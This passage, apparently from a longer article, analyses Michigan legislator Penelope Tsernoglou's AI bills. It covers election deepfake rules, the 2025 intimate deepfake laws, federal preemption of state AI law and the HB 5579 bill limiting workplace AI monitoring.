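Besides criminal charges, HB 5144 allows lawsuits to stop a deepfake. The attorney general, the person depicted, a candidate harmed by the deepfake or an organization representing deceived voters can ask a circuit court for a permanent injunction. The plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant knew the media was false. A judge can award legal costs to a successful private plaintiff and must screen out frivolous complaints.

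In committee, DeBoyer had raised the opposite danger, that a candidate embarrassed by a genuine video might persuade a judge to take it down, and the courts might not establish that it was real until after the election. Tsernoglou answered that a candidate or the attorney general would still have to prove the material was fake. "You can have witnesses, you can have evidence in court," she said, according to Michigan Public's *House Elections Committee advances AI election bills*.

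The law addresses the problem DeBoyer raised more directly than Tsernoglou's answer did, because it bars preliminary injunctions, the temporary orders that judges can issue before a case is decided. This protects genuine recordings, but it also means that a harmful fake can stay online until voting ends. The threat of prosecution may deter some people from posting deepfakes, but the law offers little practical help to a candidate who finds one circulating a week before the election.

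### Complaints and lawsuits, 2024–2026

By July 2026, according to Jackson, the law had been used only once, when a state Senate candidate sued over a false portrayal. That description fits Jason Tunney, a Republican who ran in the February 2026 special primary for the 35th District. Unlabeled AI videos had falsely shown him kissing another man and speaking in front of pro-LGBTQ messages. The attorney general's office told Michigan News Source that it had no open investigation, while Tunney said the State Police did.

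Tunney sought $150,000 in damages, according to MLive's *State Senate candidate Jason Tunney seeks $150000 in damages in deepfake lawsuit*. HB 5144 provides for injunctions and legal costs but not damages, so a damages claim would need another legal basis, such as defamation.

The disclaimer rule for ads has also been used little. State officials told Bridge Michigan in July 2026 that they had received just one complaint about undisclosed AI in an ad. The ad attacked Bridget Brink, a Democratic candidate for Congress, and showed President Trump with a folder that had her picture on it. The group behind it, Michigan Values PAC, denied using AI. For *Brink attacks Maasdam after supporter files complaint over alleged AI use* (2026), Michigan Advance ran the ad through two detection tools, and neither found strong signs of AI.

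The state's count may be incomplete. Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Complaint claims Michigan city misled voters with AI images of fantasy projects* described another complaint under the same section. Henry Yanez, a Sterling Heights council member, accused his city of using undisclosed AI images to promote a tax proposal that included a $10 million pickleball center. The city replied that it had published information for residents, not political advertising, and asked the state to dismiss the complaint.

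Brink's case also exposed a drafting problem. HB 5141 expressly covers ads about federal candidates, but it is part of the Michigan Campaign Finance Act, whose general definition of a candidate excludes people running for federal office. The Department of State was therefore not applying the disclaimer rule to federal candidates, though it was still considering whether the rule might apply to other groups that spend money on federal races. Election lawyers at Elias Law Group had separately questioned whether federal campaign finance law overrides Michigan's rules in those races.

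Few complaints could mean that the law is working, or that people seldom notice or report violations. Bierlein credits the law with preventing something worse than the exaggerated satire that Michigan saw in 2026. Ilana Beller of Public Citizen, which helped write the law, called it "really strong" compared with other states' laws. Brennen was less impressed, citing research that voters usually do not notice disclaimers. In September, Goldin (2026) reported in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* that undisclosed AI ads continued to appear across the country despite state laws.

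### Free speech and a possible revision

When the House debated the bills in 2023, Smit argued that they were open to abuse and violated the state and federal constitutions. Tsernoglou replied that fundraising emails, mailers and yard signs already needed disclaimers. According to Davidson, she told anyone who wanted to fake an opponent's words to "go on and be sleazy, no one is stopping you," as long as they followed the guidelines and let voters know.

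Her comparison fits HB 5141, which resembles existing rules on disclosing who paid for an ad and punishes most violations only with fines. HB 5144 is more open to challenge because people can be jailed under it for political speech, including unpaid speech, that lacks the label.

Federal courts have since rejected similar laws elsewhere. California's AB 2839 banned certain deceptive election content for 120 days before an election and let anyone who received it sue for damages. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", as Fortune (2024) reported. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), he reasoned that letting people answer a misleading video with their own speech would restrict expression less than banning the video. The court blocked the law permanently in August 2025.

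Michigan's law is narrower. It requires knowledge and an intent to deceive voters, allows fewer people to sue and offers them no damages. But Mendez's argument about answering speech with speech would still apply, because a Michigan candidate can also publicly deny a fake. The best response is that a denial may come too late when a convincing video appears just before an election, and that Michigan lets people publish the video if they label it.

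A ruling from Hawaii is more worrying for Michigan because the two states' laws use much the same terms. The Washington Times (2026) reported that in January 2026 Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's ban on "materially deceptive media" that risked harming a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or changing how people voted. Park found that the law discriminated by content and speaker and restricted protected political speech.

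Minnesota prohibits deepfakes meant to injure a candidate or influence an election. A federal court declined to block the law in January 2025, according to *Court Denies Preliminary Injunction Against Minnesota's Anti-"Deepfakes" Law* (Goldman, 2025). The decision gives Michigan's law only limited support, because refusing a preliminary injunction leaves a law in force without settling whether it is constitutional. None of these decisions binds the federal courts in Michigan, and according to Recording Law (2026), a legal reference site, there was no known similar ruling against Michigan's law by the middle of 2026.

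Neither the ad rule nor the deepfake rule had changed by the autumn of 2025, but the 2026 campaign for governor gave Tsernoglou a reason to reconsider them. In June, the Republican candidate Aric Nesbitt released an AI-generated ad showing him driving a tractor toward a fallen Governor Whitmer. Tsernoglou told Bridge Michigan that the sponsors "hadn't even considered" AI ads that might incite political violence, and that she would want to take another look. The ad already carried the required disclaimers, so more labels would not address her concern. The Legislature would have to restrict what such ads may show, which would be much harder to defend under the First Amendment.

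## Sexual deepfakes, federal preemption and workplace AI, 2024–2026

Tsernoglou's next AI bill dealt with sexual deepfakes, which typically put a real person's face on a naked body or into a sexual scene. She was already working on it when explicit AI-made images of the singer Taylor Swift spread online in January 2024, according to Axios' *Author of Michigan's deepfake bill wants to also ban AI porn*. The subject was related to her earlier work at End Violent Encounters, since an abuser can use a fake image, like a real one, to humiliate or blackmail a partner.

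### The first attempt

Tsernoglou introduced HB 5569, the Protection from Intimate Deep Fakes Act, in March 2024. The House Criminal Justice Committee approved it unanimously in May, and the full House passed it 108–2 on June 12, according to Michigan House Democrats. The bill lapsed when the session ended at the end of the year.

The bill more likely failed because other business took priority in the second half of an election year than because of opposition, since only two representatives had voted against it and Democrats also controlled the Senate. Nobody involved seems to have explained the failure publicly.

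### The 2025 laws

She tried again in January 2025 with Matthew Bierlein, the Republican who had sponsored the definition of AI in the 2023 election laws. Republicans now ran the House, and the two switched roles. Bierlein sponsored the main bill, HB 4047, and Tsernoglou sponsored the supporting bill, HB 4048, which added the new felony to the state's sentencing guidelines. Ten of her 43 co-sponsors were Republicans.

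The House passed both bills 104–1 in April. The Senate approved Tsernoglou's bill 32–0 on August 13, according to MichiganVotes' *2025 House Bill 4048 / Public Act 12* (2025). Governor Whitmer signed both bills on August 26, 2025, and the main act took effect the same day.

The Michigan Legislature's *Act No. 11* (2025) makes it a crime to intentionally create or share a deepfake that realistically shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows that person in a sexual act. The offender must have known, or reasonably should have known, that the deepfake would cause physical, emotional, reputational or economic harm. The act covers any fake that depends substantially on technical means, so it applies to a skillful Photoshop edit, which the 2023 election deepfake law does not cover.

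Someone who made a sexual deepfake but never showed it to anyone could in theory face charges, though a prosecutor would have to explain why the maker should have expected an unseen picture to do harm.

The basic offense is a misdemeanor with up to a year in jail, a fine of up to $3,000, or both. It becomes a felony, with up to three years in prison, a fine of up to $5,000, or both, if any of these conditions applies:

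- The person depicted loses money because of the deepfake.
- The offender intends to profit from sharing it.
- The offender runs a website, app or online service for making or sharing it.
- The offender posts it on a website.
- The offender intends to harass, threaten, extort or otherwise harm the person depicted.
- The offender has a previous conviction under the act.

Posting an image on any website is enough to make the offense a felony, so the misdemeanor mostly covers images that people keep or share privately. For example, a man who makes a fake nude photograph of a co-worker and texts it to a friend risks a year in jail, or three years if he posts it on a website. He could also face three years for the text alone if he sent it to hurt her.

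Consent is a defense only if the person depicted knowingly signed a plain-language agreement that describes the image in general terms. The act also makes exceptions for criminal investigations, reports of unlawful conduct, medical or mental health treatment, and legal proceedings. It also exempts matters of public interest if sharing the deepfake serves a lawful public purpose. In a civil case, a defendant who relies on the public-interest exception must also have clearly labeled the deepfake and tried in good faith to stop it from spreading further.

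Victims can sue for financial losses and for mental anguish, embarrassment and humiliation. They can recover the offender's profits and their own legal costs, and the court must let them file confidentially. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order while the case is pending, and disobeying an order can cost up to $1,000 a day. The election deepfake law bars temporary restraining orders. But the worry about suppressing genuine campaign videos hardly applies to fake nudes, and a delay in removing them adds to the harm.

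The act does not make websites or phone companies liable for carrying other people's deepfakes. It also protects AI developers if their tools are not meant for making nonconsensual sexual deepfakes and their terms of service forbid explicit deepfakes. A victim therefore has to find the person responsible, who may be anonymous or abroad. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 helps by requiring platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. *Michigan's Protection from Intimate Deep Fakes Act and Federal TAKE IT DOWN*, an article by the law firm Foster Swift, discusses both laws.

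### The ten-year moratorium

While HB 4047 and HB 4048 were waiting in the state Senate, Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state and local regulation of AI. This was a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides or bars state law on the same subject. Supporters had put the moratorium in the 2025 federal budget bill, a reconciliation bill that needed only a simple majority in the US Senate. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 on July 1, and President Trump signed the bill without it on July 4.

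Three days later, Tsernoglou and Bierlein announced a letter asking Michigan's members of Congress to reject preemption "in this year's reconciliation package and beyond" (Michigan House Democrats, 2025). The letter mentioned online threats to young people, AI-generated scams against older people, and new difficulties for workers and artists. It came too late to affect the budget bill, so its practical value was in warning Congress against another attempt at preemption.

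Supporters of a single national rule argue that a company selling the same AI system everywhere should not have to follow 50 sets of definitions, notices and audits. Large companies can more easily afford lawyers to track these requirements than start-ups can. And if a company follows the strictest state's rules nationwide, that state's legislators are in effect making policy for people who cannot vote them out.

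Tsernoglou answered this argument in late 2025, when supporters of preemption were considering trying next through the annual defense bill or an executive order. In Public Citizen's *Bipartisan Group of State Lawmakers Condemn Federal AI Preemption Efforts*, she argued that state laws had much in common, banning sexual images made without consent and the use of AI to deceive voters, older people and children. She added that Michigan had "only a handful of laws" on AI, all directed against harassment, deception or fraud. Bierlein joined her, although his party controlled Congress and the White House. He saw "no justification" for overriding protections that were already working.

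Her answer is convincing for deepfakes. These laws mainly punish people who misuse AI and require little of the companies that build it, so differences between states are only a small burden on developers. She exaggerated when she said all 50 states had such rules, since many had none on election deepfakes. Preemption could leave Michigan without any too, because Congress had no election deepfake law to replace the state's.

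The case for a national rule is stronger when state laws regulate how businesses run their AI systems. A company with offices in ten states might reasonably object to following ten different procedures for the same software. Tsernoglou's next major bill was of this type.

### Where preemption stands

Congress left preemption out of the defense bill, but Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. When asked about the order in February 2026, Tsernoglou did not give it much weight, Davidson reported, but she acknowledged that courts might have to decide whether Michigan could enforce new rules.

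By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). None appears to have become a general ban on state AI laws, so Michigan's remain in force. That month the state's attorney general, Dana Nessel, called for federal action against unchecked AI development (Michigan Department of Attorney General, *Attorney General Nessel Calls on Congress to Protect Americans from Unchecked AI*, 2026). Someone can want a federal law and still oppose preemption, because Congress can set a minimum standard and let states go further.

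### The workplace monitoring bill

On February 23, 2026, Tsernoglou held a press conference on employers' use of AI to monitor their staff. Julie Brixie, who had beaten her in the 2018 primary, joined her, as did leaders of the Michigan AFL-CIO (the state's largest union federation) and of unions for nurses and communications workers. Tsernoglou introduced HB 5579 the next day and thanked her "friends in labor" for helping develop it.

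The bill's title is the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Security for Employees Act, or RAISE Act. New York has a different RAISE Act, which deals with the safety of the most powerful AI models.

Republican Sarah Lightner introduced HB 4668, a Michigan bill on catastrophic risk from large models, in June 2025. The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) would require developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing power for such models within a year to publish safety plans and hire outside auditors. The plans would address risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 100 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Lightner is the only sponsor, and the bill was still in committee in March 2026, according to LegiList's *HB 4668* (2025). Tsernoglou has no known public position on it.

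HB 5579 regulates two kinds of software. An automated decisions tool is a computational process that assists or replaces human judgment in employment decisions. An electronic monitoring tool collects data on what employees do or communicate without someone observing them directly. According to BillTrack50's *MI HB5579* (2026), employers generally could not use either kind to make employment decisions, but they could use automated tools to screen large numbers of job applicants for set criteria or job skills.

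Employers could still monitor employees for certain purposes, such as measuring production, assessing performance, complying with the law and keeping employees safe. Before monitoring began, an employer would have to assess the tool for bias, discrimination and threats to privacy, and publish the results. The employer would also have to give employees written notice and get their written consent, and employees could opt out without penalty. If there were a union, the employer would have to bargain over the technology.

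An earlier Michigan bill, *House Bill No. 4456* of May 2025, was far more modest. It would have let covered employers monitor employees' communications as long as they had a policy and disclosed it.

HB 5579 would also bar employers from keeping records for more than three years or selling information about employees and applicants. Michigan News Source reported that the bill would restrict the collection of health data and prohibit surveillance in bathrooms and locker rooms. According to Michigan AFL-CIO's *Labor and allies point to negative impacts of AI already affecting Michigan* (2026), it would also forbid employers from using AI to set wages.

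Another provision would protect people who disagree with an AI tool. For example, if software advised that a patient was stable but an experienced nurse thought the patient was getting worse, the hospital could not punish the nurse for ignoring the software, according to Michigan House Democrats (2026). Employees could also challenge a poor performance score from an AI tool, as Driscoll (2026) explained in *Michigan's New Bill Takes Aim at AI Employee Surveillance*.

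### Docking pay for an idle mouse

One of Tsernoglou's examples at the press conference was an employer that docks a worker's pay when a computer mouse does not move for more than two minutes. A worker earning $24 an hour who spent 17 minutes on the phone with a customer without moving the mouse would lose 15 minutes' pay, or $6, if the software deducted every idle minute after the second.

Under HB 5579, the tracking and the deduction would raise separate issues. The tracker is a monitoring tool, and the employer could argue that it measures production or performance, which the bill allows. The employer would still have to publish an impact assessment, give notice and get the worker's written consent, and the worker could opt out of tracking.

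The deduction would probably be illegal even if the worker had agreed to the tracking. The software would be cutting pay for idle time without human judgment, and the exception for screening job applicants would not apply. The ban on setting wages with AI would probably also prohibit it.

The case would be harder to judge if the software only reported the idle time and a supervisor then decided to cut the worker's pay. The employer could say that a person made the decision and that the bill permits monitoring to assess performance. But the worker would have a good reply, because the definition of an automated decisions tool includes software that assists human judgment. The worker could also challenge the report by pointing out the telephone call.

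Some such deductions may already be illegal, because federal wage rules count short rest breaks as paid working time. HB 5579 would regulate the tracking itself.

### Employers' objections

The Michigan Chamber of Commerce responded on February 25 with *Michigan lawmakers propose strict limits on how employers can use AI* (2026), which argued that employers need flexibility to use AI for safety, productivity and competitiveness. The Chamber warned that the assessments, audits, fines and damages would create legal risks even for companies that used the tools responsibly. It also wanted the debate to rest on verified facts, not "isolated anecdotes" such as the idle mouse.

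In reply, Tsernoglou's release cites figures that 74% of employers use some form of online monitoring and 67% use biometric tracking, such as facial recognition or fingerprint scans, but it attributes them only to "recent studies". The figures suggest that monitoring is common, but a fingerprint scanner on a door is very different from software that cuts someone's pay. The Chamber is right that they do not show how often employers do the worst things on the sponsors' list.

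The sponsors' argument about errors and bias is stronger. Tsernoglou cited facial recognition software that judges employees by their expressions or movements, which could penalize people whose faces the system reads badly. Jeff Breslin, a nurse who leads the union at Lansing's Sparrow Hospital, worried that managers would discipline staff based on automated reports that miss the details of patient care, according to *Michigan Democrats, labor unions push bill to limit AI workplace surveillance* (Murphy, 2026). These problems are hard to correct when employees do not know a tool is scoring them, so notice and a right to challenge the result are reasonable remedies even if serious abuse is rare.

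Companies that sell monitoring software say it reduces wasted time. One of them, KeepActive, advertises that simply installing its software "helps keep them all in check", as Michigan Public's *Democrat-led bill looks to regulate AI workplace monitoring in Michigan* (2026) reported. The unions object to this constant pressure. Driscoll cites findings that nearly half of employees would consider leaving if monitoring increased, and that almost a quarter take fewer breaks to avoid looking idle.

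Connecticut and Delaware already require written notice of electronic monitoring, so that part of the bill should be workable. The opt-out is more difficult. Consent means little if workers could lose their jobs for refusing, which is a good reason to protect those who refuse. But a bank may need to record who opens customers' accounts, and an unlimited opt-out could let employees avoid being recorded.

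The definition of an automated decisions tool is also broad. Read literally, "any computational process" that assists an employment decision could include a spreadsheet that ranks salespeople for annual bonuses. Legislators could address much of the Chamber's objection by narrowing that definition and listing the kinds of monitoring that employees cannot refuse, while keeping the limits on pay, discipline and the sale of data.

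### The bill's progress

All 48 of HB 5579's sponsors are Democrats. Tsernoglou gave copies of the bill to several Republicans, reasoning that workers "of all political parties" probably do not want their employers to spy on them, but none had signed on by the time she introduced it. The sexual deepfake bills had attracted Republicans easily, perhaps because they put almost no obligations on businesses.

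The House sent HB 5579 to its Economic Competitiveness Committee on February 24, and LegiScan's *MI HB5579* (2026) shows no hearing or vote since. On June 24, Democratic Senator Darrin Camilleri introduced a Senate version, SB 1077, which went to the Labor Committee. LegiScan's *MI SB1077* (2026) lists 17 Democratic sponsors and one from outside the party. Neither bill is likely to pass before the session ends in December, while Republicans still control the House. Supporters could introduce new versions in January, when the Democratic majorities elected in November 2026 take office in both chambers.
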